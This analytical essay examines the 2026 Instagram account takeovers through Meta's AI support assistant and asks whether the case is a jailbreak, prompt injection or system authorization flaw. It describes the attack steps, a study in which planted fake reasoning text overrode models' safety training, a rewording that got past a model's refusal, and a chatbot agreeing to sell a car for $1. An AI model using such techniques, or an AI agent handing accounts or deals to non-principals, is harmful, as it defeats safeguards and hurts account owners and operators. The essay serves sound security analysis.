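# When an AI agent works as designed and still serves an attacker: jailbreak, prompt injection or a separate class of vulnerability

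## The Instagram account takeovers of 2026 and the terms needed to discuss them

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted support tool. Meta, which owns Instagram, had built the tool for people locked out of their accounts. The attackers opened a support chat, named someone else's account and asked the assistant to use an email address they controlled. The tool then sent that address what they needed to set a new password. They did this without guessing any passwords or having access to their victims' email.

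Security researchers call an attack a jailbreak when the attacker gets a model to do what its safety rules forbid, and a prompt injection when untrusted text overrides the trusted instructions the AI is following. Both terms suggest that the AI departed from what its makers wanted. Meta denied that this happened in the Instagram takeovers. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to state attorneys general, Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug elsewhere in the software let the attackers in. If Meta is right, an AI agent can work as designed and still serve an attacker. It is open to argument whether the existing terms cover such a case or a new one is needed.

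Meta announced the assistant in December 2025 and promised "faster and simpler" account recovery, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). Koebler's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (2026), published by 404 Media, reports that in March 2026 Meta said it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, with the power to reset passwords. Meta had reasons to automate this work. Under the old process, the owner of a locked account could spend weeks going back and forth with a ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site. Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), published by The New York Times, reports that Meta also credits its automated agents with a 30% rise last year in the number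 of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts.

### How the attack worked

Most of what the public knows about the method comes from videos and screenshots that attackers shared on Telegram. Press accounts of this material largely agree on the order of events.

The attacker first found out roughly where the account's owner lived. Koebler saw long lists of desirable usernames on Telegram, each with a city beside it. The attacker then matched that location using a VPN, which makes internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else. Meta's systems treat a familiar location as a sign that the owner is logging in, so the match avoided triggering the automated protections.

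Next the attacker started an ordinary password reset for the target's account, chose to continue in a chat with the support assistant, and asked it to link a new email address. In one video, the attacker begins with "Just link my new email address", gives the username and the address, promises to send the code and ends with a thank-you. A real customer might write the same message, which contains no hidden text, no story about special permission and no command to disregard any rule.

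The assistant sent an eight-digit code to the new address, and the attacker typed it into the chat. In a news account that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), a "Reset Password" button then appeared; Koebler describes a reset email instead. Either way, the attacker chose a new password and gained control of the account. TechCrunch independently verified one step, the code's arrival in the public inbox shown in the video, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account*.

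Some attempts set off a stricter identity check. The attackers then apparently made deepfake videos of the account owners from pictures on Instagram, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026). This is a more familiar kind of fraud, and no public record shows how often it happened.

Some of the attackers wanted publicity. Pro-Iranian images and messages briefly appeared on the dormant Instagram account of the Obama White House and on that of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Others wanted the usernames, since a very short name or a common word can sell for a lot of money. The hackers who released the video claimed to have taken names that could be resold for more than half a million dollars in total. Reporters also listed the beauty retailer Sephora and Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher who once worked for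 Meta, among the victims. The evidence linking these accounts to the support tool varies. Isaac and Tan found the Space Force official and the security company SimpliSafe in Meta's internal documents, whereas the first reports on Sephora relied mainly on timing.

### The parts of the case

The *model* is the trained language model alone. It takes in text and produces text, and cannot act on an Instagram account by itself. An *agent* is a model connected to tools that let it act. Meta's assistant was an agent because it could send codes and start a password reset. The *system* includes the agent, the back-end software on Meta's servers, the permissions Meta gave the agent, and the checks around it. Those checks included location screening, the comparison of email addresses, which failed, and the second login step that some users had switched on.

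The *operator* is the organisation that deploys an agent and writes its standing instructions, in this case Meta. Often the operator is a shop or a bank that has bought access to another company's model, and the two can then disagree about who was at fault for a failure. Meta had no separate model provider to blame, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study comparing AI incidents with companies' risk disclosures, lists Meta as both the provider and the deployer of the assistant.

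A *principal* is a person or organisation on whose behalf the agent is meant to act. Meta was a principal of its support assistant, and so was the rightful owner of an account whenever that owner asked for help. The attacker was not a principal, despite being the only human in the conversation. In account recovery, nobody can assume that the person typing is the one the assistant is meant to serve, though people tend to equate the two. The service exists for people who have lost the usual means of showing who they are, so an impostor and an owner may give the same story and the same username, which anyone can look up.

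Commentators on the case most often conflated the last two terms. *Authentication* means establishing who is making a request. *Authorization* means establishing whether that requester may have the action done. An office badge shows that its holder is an employee, but not whether that employee may see the payroll. For a password reset, the two are nearly the same because normally only an account's owner has the right to reset its password, so proof of ownership would have settled both questions.

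The one-time code proved only that the person in the chat could read mail at the new address, which that person had just supplied, and not that they owned the Instagram account. Dan Moore of the identity-software company FusionAuth said in CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot* that the code confirmed the new address was valid, but nobody had verified who was asking. He took the case as evidence that authorization is a harder problem for AI agents than authentication. TNW's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* concluded that Meta had automated recovery and dropped the step in which a requester proves their identity, which is a failure of authentication. Meta's own letter also uses the word "authentication" for the check it promises to repair.

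The two descriptions are compatible because a request made through an agent comes from both the agent and whoever prompted it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that forwards a payment request from a malicious email. The payment service correctly authenticates the agent, which has a valid credential, but cannot detect that the payment exceeds what the human user allowed. Something similar may have happened at Meta. The back-end software could well have recognised that a request came from Meta's own support tool, but it needed to check whether the person using the tool had any right to the account. Meta has not described its internal design in enough detail for outsiders to be sure.

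### Meta's explanation

Meta's fullest public account is in the letter to Nebraska's attorney general, signed by Amber Hannah, a lawyer in the company's incident response team. In the letter, Meta describes High Touch Support, an "AI-assisted" tool for users who cannot get into their accounts. Users can ask it to email them a password reset link, and it should first check that the address they typed matches the one on record for the account. Meta wrote that, because of "a bug in a separate code path", the system did not properly make this check. When somebody supplied an address that had never belonged to the account, the system sent the link there instead of refusing the request.

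Meta roughly distinguishes between the agent, which took a request and passed it on, and the surrounding software system, which failed to stop it. But the full letter is less consistent than the sentence the press quoted. In the first paragraph, Meta tells the attorney general of a vulnerability "in an Instagram account recovery support tool", High Touch Support, and in a later paragraph it states that the tool worked properly. Meta does not define "tool", but in the second passage the word most likely means only the conversational part.

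Andy Stone, a spokesman, later made the same point more plainly to The New York Times, saying that some of the company's "internal back-end checks" had failed, "but it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Of those who have commented publicly, only Meta had access to the code, so its explanation carries some weight. But Meta also had an obvious interest in attributing the takeovers to a broken check, because it was selling AI agents to businesses that same month and an assistant that hands over accounts to anyone who asks would be a far more alarming fault. The repairs it reported at least fit its explanation, since none involved retraining the model or changing the assistant's instructions. Meta told Nebraska that it had disabled the tool on the day it identified the attack, which took the faulty code path out of use, and had cancelled every outstanding reset link that this path had generated.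 It put all potentially affected accounts behind a compulsory security checkpoint and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised that, before relaunching the tool, it would make the recovery process check the supplied address against existing account information "before any password reset is initiated". It also began a review of similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

Meta's internal documents describe the shutdown somewhat differently. Isaac and Tan quote a decision to "leave all products on" and pause a single experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", while keeping all other entry points available. That experiment may have been the tool that the letter describes as disabled. Both statements would then be true, but the letter would make the step sound larger than it was. This remains a guess because the product names do not match.

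### How many accounts, and over what period

Meta counted different things in its legal notices and its internal documents. Newspapers most often quoted the total from the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), a public register in which companies must report how many people a breach affected.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20,225 | Maine Attorney General | People affected in total, 30 of them in Maine |
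| 37 | Meta | Potentially affected users in Nebraska |
| About 34,000 | Isaac and Tan, from internal documents | Instagram accounts affected |
| About 20,000 | Isaac and Tan, from internal documents | Accounts that attackers breached, with access to personal data |
| More than 3,500 | Isaac and Tan, from internal documents | Accounts whose usernames attackers took over and changed |

According to the letter to Nebraska, Meta counted users in that state who had a password reset through the support tool, had no two-factor authentication and had probably had an intruder in their account. (Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.) Meta calls the result an "upper bound" because some of those people may have recovered their own accounts. It presumably counted the national total of 20,225 the same way. *Meta confirms thousands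 of Instagram accounts were hacked*, published by this week in security, gives that total as "at least" 20,225, although Meta's wording implies that it is a maximum.

The internal figure of about 20,000 breached accounts is close to the Maine total. That leaves some 14,000 accounts that Meta counted as affected but not as breached. For many of these, an attacker may have obtained a password reset but been stopped by the second login step. Isaac and Tan do not break down the number.

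The Maine register lists 17 April 2026 as the day of the breach and 31 May, a little over six weeks later, as the day Meta discovered it. Meta scheduled its notices to users for 19 June. Telegram posts suggest an earlier start. Koebler cites a channel that first posted about the vulnerability at the end of March and later wrote that the method had been "quietly working for months". People who trade in stolen accounts like to boast, and a post in March does not prove a successful takeover in March. But Meta extended its AI support to all accounts that month, so the timing is possible, and if the channel is right, some takeovers may fall outside the period Meta reported. The New York Times article is inconsistent about when hackers discovered the bug, giving May in its text and March in a photo caption.

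The end date is slightly uncertain too. Stone announced on 1 June that the company had resolved the issue, and people in hacking channels also said the method had stopped working, but the newsletter this week in security noted that some people were still reporting hacks in the following days. Malwarebytes relayed a report of a second technique, in which attackers ran a modified copy of the Instagram app and sent the assistant prompts with hidden characters. If the report is accurate, this was a different attack, much closer to the usual idea of manipulating a model.

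### Where the accounts conflict

The most important disagreement between the videos and Meta's letter concerns the email address. In the videos, the attacker asks the assistant to link a new address to the account, receives a code there, and only then resets the password. Meta's letter describes one fault, a password-reset link sent to an address with no connection to the account, and doesn't mention linking an address or receiving a code.

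These versions imply different defects. If the assistant added the attacker's address to the account record before the reset, a check comparing the reset address with the record would have passed without any bug. The fault would then be that the assistant had let a stranger add an address. If, as Meta says, the address never went on file, the check should have failed, and the bug is enough to explain the takeovers. The promised repair would also work only if Meta's version is right. Comparing the address with existing account information stops a reset link from going to a stranger's inbox, unless the stranger can change that information first.

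TechCrunch's test of the public inbox supports the videos' claim that a code went to the attacker's address. It does not show what Meta's software wrote into the account record. The attacker asked to "link" the new address, but the back end may have used it only as a destination for the code. If so, the videos and the letter describe the same process, the videos as it appeared in the chat window and the letter as it ran on the server. This is the simplest way to reconcile them. A technical report from Meta could confirm or refute it, but Meta does not appear to have published one.

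The second disagreement, over whether the attack defeated two-factor authentication, is easier to resolve. In early coverage, The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* said that the protection had been "bypassed entirely", and CPO Magazine relayed the same complaint from some victims. But according to KrebsOnSecurity, the hackers who released the video admitted that their method failed against any account with a second factor, even a code sent by text message. Meta said the same in its letter. Engadget corrected its story on 10 June and explained how the confusion could have arisen. The attackers could request a password reset for a protected account but could not get into it afterwards, and an owner who found the password changed might well conclude that the protection had failed. The weight of the evidence is against a bypass, which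 matters for the rest of the case because it means that at least one check outside the agent worked.

### What has happened since

Several law firms announced in June that they were looking into class actions (The Daily Hodl, 2026). By early December 2026 no lawsuit or regulator's finding had come to light, so no one with the power to demand the code has tested Meta's account. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, still uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" in its description of the case (*Incident 1510*). Meta changed what it tells investors about this kind of risk, though apparently without giving particulars. *Whose Risks Count?* classes its disclosure after the incident as "Revised, unspecific".

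### One event under three labels

Observers who had seen much the same videos gave the attack different names. Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness* reports that cybersecurity experts who spoke to Reuters treated it as an example of "prompt injection". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought it "hardly even qualifies" as that (he wrote "prompt infection") and concluded that nobody should connect a support bot to one-step account takeovers. Malwarebytes called the assistant a "confused deputy", a term from the 1980s for a program that has more authority than its caller and is led to use it for the caller's ends. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* calls the problem an "authorization flaw" and says the attackers exploited no software vulnerability, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's letter reporting one.

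Other observers used no technical category. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, compared the attack to the social engineering of human support staff, in which fraudsters have long persuaded staff to give them access to other people's accounts. Schneier blamed the technology itself. He wrote that Meta had probably blocked this one tactic, but that many others exist and nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots built on language models are "not trustworthy enough for this application".

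Each label identifies a different fault. Prompt injection is a fault in how a model handles the text it reads, and the fix would start with the model or with whatever filters its input. Calling the assistant a confused deputy calls into question the authority Meta gave it. An authorization flaw is in the back end, where Meta says it found the bug. These may be competing diagnoses or descriptions of the same failure at different levels. Which they are depends largely on what Meta designed the assistant to do when a stranger asked it for help, and therefore on how much "functioned as intended" can cover.

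## What it means for an agent to function as designed

When Meta wrote that its recovery tool "functioned as intended", it could have meant any of four things:

- The model behaved as its developer had trained it to behave.
- The agent followed its operator's instructions.
- Each component of the system met its specification.
- The whole system did what its owner wanted.

People rarely separate these four claims because all of them are true of a well-made system. But some can be true while others are false. If a model trained to be agreeable ignores an instruction to ask for identification, it has behaved as trained, but the agent has disobeyed its operator. The claim about training is the least informative of the four, since everything a model outputs results from its training in some way. It is informative only if the developer had a specific behaviour in mind, such as refusing to help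 with fraud.

The whole system can fail its owner even when the other three claims are true. Suppose a company builds an agent for account recovery. The developer trained the model to be polite and to do what the operator asks, and it does. The operator instructs the agent to collect a username and an email address and pass both to a reset service. The service's engineers designed it to send a reset link to any address it receives, because they assumed that the caller had already checked the address. Whoever wrote the agent's instructions assumed that the service would check it. An attacker can therefore enter a stranger's username with their own email address, receive the link and take over the account, even though every part of the system worked as designed.

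### Failure without malfunction

Safety engineers knew this pattern long before AI agents existed. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls it a "component interaction accident" and contrasts it with an accident in which a part breaks. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost during its descent. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded, which was expected behavior. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

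Leveson's argument depends on a strict definition of failure, in which a component fails only when it does not perform the function set by its requirements. A component that meets its requirements has therefore not failed, even if those requirements call for behaviour that harms the larger system. Reliability is the probability that something meets its requirements over time and under given conditions, whereas safety is the absence of unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while leaking toxins is reliable but unsafe. Making each part more reliable therefore cannot prevent an accident in which no part failed. Leveson wants engineers to enforce limits on the behaviour of the whole system, and in a passage quoted in *System safety* (2018), a blog post on her work, she calls safety "a control problem rather than a reliability problem".

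Car safety standards make a similar distinction. ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction, and it assumes that the intended functions are themselves safe. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. These come either from a technical limit, as when an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead, or from an "insufficiency of specification", as when a cruise control follows too closely because its designers never fully specified the distance.

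ISO concedes that one could treat these insufficiencies as ordinary systematic faults, but justifies the separate standard on the practical ground that they need different countermeasures. According to Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, the material was meant to be Part 14 of ISO 26262 and became a separate document partly because its scope and complexity had delayed the revision.

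Philosophers have asked whether software can malfunction at all. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish two ways an artefact can go wrong. It *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than one may justifiably expect of its type, like a worn windscreen wiper that leaves streaks. It *misfunctions* if it can do its job but also has a harmful side effect that a comparable product would avoid. Their example is a gas oven sold without an adequate heat shield, which cooked food properly but scorched the floor underneath, even though no part of it had broken. A car's exhaust is not a misfunction on this account, as long as no comparable car can run without it.

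Floridi and colleagues then argue that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction. Every copy does exactly what the code specifies unless the hardware fails, so no copy is worse than the others. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them, the program adds correctly and the mistake is the programmer's. A single copy cannot misfunction by itself either, because all the copies share the same design. Only a type of software can misfunction, and only by comparison with an actual or possible alternative that does the same work without the side effect. Even then, they attribute the problem to the design or the specification.

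If they are right, "it worked as designed" is true of nearly all software, so it excuses nobody. The faulty code path that Meta blamed also ran exactly as written. To say that the assistant worked and the code path did not, Meta has to compare both with what its engineers intended.

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument. It assumes, they write, that software is a self-contained unit and that engineers use it to control a machine completely. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault in it, and many people and processes have a hand in creating and running it, so its performance can vary although the hardware is sound and nobody made a design error. A note about the paper on the website Understanding Software (2025) adds that there is generally no single answer to what failed, why, or who could have foreseen it.

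Their objection looks even stronger for language models. Developers do not write a model's replies line by line, and the same request can produce different replies. An agent that nearly always asks for identification but occasionally doesn't performs worse on some runs than its operator may justifiably expect. That is very close to dysfunction as Floridi and colleagues define it. They could answer that the variation is part of the design, but an operator who wrote "always ask for identification" would hardly accept that.

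All of this work is about accidents, so it supports only limited conclusions about attacks. Floridi and colleagues define misfunction as an effect of normal use, and a thief's use of a recovery tool is normal only in that it looks like everyone else's. ISO goes further and excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse from ISO 21448, leaving attacks on vehicles to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The car industry's example therefore supports a separate category for hazards without malfunction, but it is not a precedent for a separate category of attack.

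### Which readings of the Instagram case the record permits

In the Instagram takeovers, the system did not do what Meta wanted. Whether the agent followed its instructions depends on which part of the system was supposed to verify that the person asking owned the account. Meta has not published those instructions, and its letter to Nebraska does not describe them.

Meta may have instructed the assistant to verify ownership, and the assistant may have skipped the step. In that case it did not function as designed, and Meta's statement is wrong. this week in security leans toward this explanation when it says that hackers "tricked" the chatbot and that it "complied anyway". But the assistant would have complied whether or not it had that instruction, so its compliance is not evidence that it skipped one.

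If, as Meta says, the check belonged to the back end, the agent followed its instructions and another component failed to meet its specification.

Nobody may also have assigned any part of the system to check ownership on this path, as in the invented company above. Every component could then have met its specification. Meta's wording is weak evidence against this. It reported a "bug" and promised to "fix the authentication check", which suggests that somebody had at least planned a check, but companies also call it a bug when they forgot to build something.

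In the opening message that Koebler quotes, the attacker promises to send the code before the assistant has asked for one. The attacker evidently knew the routine in advance, and a routine that predictable was more likely written by Meta than improvised by the model. The scale of the takeovers also suggests that Meta wrote it, because an instruction that the model only sometimes neglected would probably have given attackers inconsistent results, although nobody has published their success rate. If Meta did write the routine, the assistant carried it out as instructed.

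Koebler also quotes the feature's product page, where Meta promised "Account security and recovery". This is good evidence of what Meta wanted the service to achieve but weak evidence of what it instructed the assistant to do, because an operator can easily want security without writing the instruction or the code that would provide it.

The agent probably did follow its instructions, but Meta admits that not every component met its specification, so the case is a less pure example than the Mars Polar Lander. It is closer to another disaster that Leveson discusses, the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge, which killed 193 people. The crewman responsible for closing the bow doors was asleep. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them, so he could only assume that they were shut. One person failed to do his job,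 and the ship's design let everyone else carry on as though he had done it. If Meta's assistant had no way to check whether the back end had compared the addresses, it was in much the same position as the captain.

### Two replacement tests

Two counterfactual questions can narrow down where the fault lay. Would the attack still succeed if the model followed its operator's instructions perfectly and everything else stayed the same? Would it still succeed if the model were replaced by a plain web form, with boxes for a username and an email address, that called the same back-end functions?

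Suppose Meta had made the assistant responsible for verifying ownership and had given it the means, such as access to the address on file. A perfectly obedient model would compare the two addresses and refuse the attacker. The web form would let the attacker through, because the only safeguard depended on judgement, which the form lacks. These results would show that the model failed to follow an instruction and that Meta was wrong to rely on a model alone to protect people's accounts.

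If, as Meta maintains, the back end was responsible for the check, the model passes on the request as instructed, the faulty code sends the link, and the attacker gets in. The web form produces the same result. In that case, the attack does not require a language model, and a better model would not have stopped it. The outcome is the same if nobody was responsible for the check.

The security company Check Point similarly wrote in a blog post on the case that an AI system can follow its instructions perfectly and still cause a serious incident if the controls around it are weak. The company relied on press reports, so its post shows only that this could have happened. Willison's criticism that Meta had given a chatbot the ability to "fast-forward" through the entire recovery process also still applies after both replacements, because a form with the power to skip steps would be just as dangerous.

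The two tests can give four combinations of results, and each points to a different fault.

| Succeeds against a perfectly obedient model? | Succeeds against a plain web form? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | In the instructions or the back end |
| No | Yes | In the model's disobedience, and in the lack of any other safeguard |
| Yes | No | In how much the operator lets the agent decide from what it reads |
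| No | No | In the model's disobedience |

The hardest attacks to classify are those that work against a model that obeys its instructions but not against a fixed form. For example, an agent might be told to refund customers whenever the correspondence shows that a parcel arrived damaged, and an attacker might forge an email from the courier saying so. An obedient model would accept the email as genuine and issue the refund without breaking any instruction. The email would not affect a form that accepts only an order number and looks up the courier's own records. The attacker exploits the agent's ability to act on ordinary language, which is the reason for using an agent at all. By Meta's account, the Instagram takeovers were not this kind of attack.

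The tests identify the mechanism of an attack but not how the flaw arose. The form has to call the same code path as the assistant, and Instagram's ordinary reset page may not have done so. The attackers presumably switched to the chat because the ordinary route would not send a code to an address they chose. Meta may have created the faulty path specifically for the assistant. If so, the decision to deploy an AI agent helped cause the flaw, even though the flaw itself had nothing to do with AI.

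It is harder to say what an agent must do to fully obey a vague instruction. If Meta told the assistant only to "help account owners regain access", a model that took this literally might help anyone who claimed to be an owner, while a more careful one would require proof.

### Whether an agent that serves a thief can be working

This vagueness strengthens an obvious objection. Meta built the assistant to help account owners. When it helped a thief take an owner's account, it did the opposite of its job, so it seems perverse to say it was working.

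The usual reply is that the objection confuses purpose with specification. The assistant's purpose was to get owners back into their accounts, but its specification may have required only that it collect an address and pass it on. Floridi and colleagues answer a similar objection about a camera that takes good pictures but overheats. They prefer to call the absence of burns a constraint on how the camera does its job, rather than part of its function. If a function had to exclude harms, the list of harms would never end and the idea of a function would become useless. Leveson similarly separates a system's mission from its constraints.

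This reply is sound for the agent, since somebody who passes on a form as instructed has done the task, whatever the next office does with it. The reply is much less convincing for the recovery service as a whole. A camera that burns its user has still taken the picture, but a recovery service that gives an account to a stranger has not recovered it. Recovery includes establishing ownership, just as air traffic control includes keeping aircraft apart, which Leveson herself gives as a case where safety is part of the mission.

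An operator also cannot rule out a failure by leaving requirements out of the specification, because Leveson measures failure against requirements that are "either specified or assumed". Everyone involved, including Meta, assumed that only an account's owner should be able to recover it. The conversational part of High Touch Support may therefore have "functioned as intended", but High Touch Support did not function as intended as a way of recovering accounts.

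## What counts as a jailbreak

"Jailbreaking" first meant removing a phone's restrictions, as owners of early iPhones did to install software Apple had not approved. By March 2023 the word was also used for chatbots. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an article Willison quoted that month, uses it to mean tricking ChatGPT into behaving badly. The comparison is loose because a chatbot's user only supplies text, rather than altering the software as a phone's owner does.

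Some attacks are jailbreaks by anyone's definition. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose research Willison described in June 2026, tested a request for a guide to making cocaine in which the user also mentions wearing a green shirt. They added a claim, written in the style of a model's private reasoning, that policy allowed such advice if the user was wearing green. Models such as gpt-oss-20b could treat this text as their own reasoning and override their training. When the researchers reworded such passages to no longer resemble a model's reasoning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

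In a jailbreak, a user defeats a safety rule by using a trick to get past a refusal. Published definitions differ on which of these features an attack must have.

### Three criteria

One criterion is that the attack defeats the model's safety rules. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) write in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that jailbreaks try to "bypass safety alignment to elicit prohibited content", where safety alignment is the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Willison (2024), in a passage reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, similarly describes attacks that "subvert safety filters built into the LLMs themselves". Getting a model to break a shop's rule about discounts would not count as a jailbreak under either definition, because the rule came from the shop rather than the model's developer.

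Microsoft defines the term more broadly. In a June 2024 post, it describes a jailbreak as a technique that can make guardrails fail, and its examples of the resulting harm include a system violating "its operators' policies". The definition from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), is somewhere in between. It refers to restrictions on a model's outputs, and the defences NIST considers include the operator's standing instructions as well as safety training.

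Another criterion is that the attacker is the user. Hofer and colleagues treat this as typical of jailbreaks, but NIST makes it part of the definition: a jailbreak is a kind of "direct prompting attack", which the system's primary user carries out. Microsoft disagrees. Its post describes a "classic" jailbreak as one in which an authorized user tries to extend their own powers over the system, but a third party can also cause a jailbreak by planting text in an email that the system will read. Microsoft's view is more convincing, because planted text that gets a model to write bomb instructions defeats the same training that a user's own request would have to defeat, and the developer has the same weakness to fix.

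The remaining criterion is technique. NIST gives "circumventing refusal behavior" as its example of a jailbreak's purpose and catalogues ways of doing it. An attacker can tell the model to play a character with no scruples, to begin its answer by agreeing, or to avoid the language of refusal. They can also put the request into a code or a less common language that the safety training did not cover. The Crescendo attack leads up to the forbidden request through a series of harmless-looking messages. In Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024), Microsoft's Mark Russinovich says all jailbreaks narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is "willing to do". By that account, getting a model to do something it was already willing to do is not a jailbreak.

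Sander Schulhoff, who organised a large competition in attacking language models, writes in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* that he used to think jailbreaking meant getting a chatbot to say things against a company's terms of service. After a public discussion that included Willison, he settled on bypassing safety mechanisms. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison uses the term more loosely for attackers "directly tricking an LLM into doing something embarrassing", which need not involve a safety rule.

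### A refusal circumvented, but perhaps no rule broken

In June 2026 the US government acted on one interpretation of "jailbreak" when it issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government acted, as the company understands it, because officials believed somebody had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

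Fortune (2026) attributes the discovery to researchers at Amazon and says the technique was essentially the prompt "Fix this code". Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid. In the post Willison quotes, she explains that the researchers gave the models code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that test the patches, which took several steps.

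Judged by technique, this looks like a jailbreak, because a change of wording got past a refusal. Moussouris denied that it was a guardrail bypass. In her view, defenders ask for such repairs every day, and she told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended". Anthropic called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as opposed to a universal one that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company had an obvious interest in making the finding sound minor. Two weeks later, the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the severity as contested.

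The disagreement is partly about which requests Anthropic meant its model to refuse. The new wording evaded the rule if the rule was against helping people find exploitable flaws. But if the rule was against helping attackers, and repairing code was always allowed, the first refusal was a mistake and the second answer was correct. A refusal is poor evidence of what the rule is, because models also refuse requests their developers want them to fulfill. Anthropic admits that many users complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

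### The Chevrolet dealer's chatbot

According to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), an attacker "tricked" a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into selling a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. This is the best-known case of a customer outwitting a company's chatbot, and it involved no dangerous information.

The attacker was the user, so the case easily passes that test. It fails the strict form of the safety-rules test. Selling a car too cheaply harms the dealer, but developers do not train models to refuse low prices, and the same sentence would be unobjectionable from a bot giving away a prize. The rule was the dealership's own commercial rule. That is enough under Microsoft's definition if the dealership had a pricing policy and some guardrail to enforce it. The case also fits Willison's looser phrase about embarrassment.

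Whether the customer circumvented anything depends on how the bot was set up and what the customer typed. If the dealer had told the bot never to quote a price and the customer talked it out of that instruction, the customer used a technique much like those in NIST's catalogue. If the bot had no instructions about prices, it agreed with a customer, as a model trained to be agreeable tends to do. Describing the bot as "tricked" implies that the customer got around an instruction, but doesn't establish that this happened.

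Calling the sale a jailbreak is harmless in conversation but doesn't help whoever has to prevent another such sale. The model's developer cannot know what each dealer's cars cost, but the dealer can keep the bot from making offers or have ordinary software check every price.

### The argument that the Instagram attack was a jailbreak

People who call the Instagram takeovers a jailbreak seem to have something like the following argument in mind:

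1. The attacker was the person using the assistant.
2. Meta did not allow people to take over accounts they did not own.
3. The attacker's messages got the assistant to help with exactly that.
4. When a user's messages get a model to do something forbidden, that is a jailbreak.

The attacker was clearly the user. They were not one of the assistant's principals, but neither NIST's nor Microsoft's definition requires the user to be one. Microsoft's description of a "classic" jailbreak also fits the attacker's aim quite well, since anyone could use the support chat and the attacker wanted to gain powers that the chat was not supposed to give them.

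The argument uses "forbidden" without separating the company's rules from the assistant's. Meta certainly forbade account theft, but the conclusion follows only if the assistant itself had a rule against what it did, and the argument gives no evidence of one. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta lists asking for a reset link by email among the ordinary things a user can do with the tool. According to Meta, checking the address was the back end's job.

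Meta has not published the assistant's instructions. If they required the assistant to establish ownership first, it broke an operator's rule, and Microsoft's definition might apply. Willison's 2024 definition would still exclude the case, because a rule about who may recover an account is not a safety filter built into the model.

A second objection is that the attackers did not have to overcome a refusal. Reuters writes that they "talk[ed]" the chatbot into handing over access and that it "was persuaded", which suggests some resistance. Other reports describe none. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) says the bot "happily" obliged, and Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) says that, apart from using a VPN, the hackers did nothing of note to convince it. The opening message that the attackers published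 is better evidence than these journalists' descriptions of much the same material, and it contains nothing from NIST's catalogue. The bot may have refused earlier wordings, since attackers tend to share only the attempts that worked, but nobody has reported any refusals.

The attackers did get around other protections. They used a VPN to defeat Meta's location screening, and some of them apparently used deepfake videos against the stricter identity check. Microsoft's phrase about failing guardrails is a poor fit for these methods, because the same post describes a jailbreak as talking around a guardrail with "an appropriately crafted input", and a VPN gives the model no such input. If fooling a location check counted as a jailbreak, much ordinary bank fraud would count too.

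Avoiding a refusal by withholding a fact is not enough to make an attack a jailbreak. Defenders of the label can also reply that the attacker circumvented a restriction by keeping quiet, since the assistant would presumably have refused someone who admitted that the account belonged to a stranger. But an impostor who gives a bank clerk a false name has not persuaded the clerk to break the bank's rules. The clerk is still trying to follow them and has the wrong facts. If this counted as circumvention, every undetected lie to a chatbot would be a jailbreak, and the word would no longer distinguish an attack on a model's restrictions from an attack on the information it relies on.

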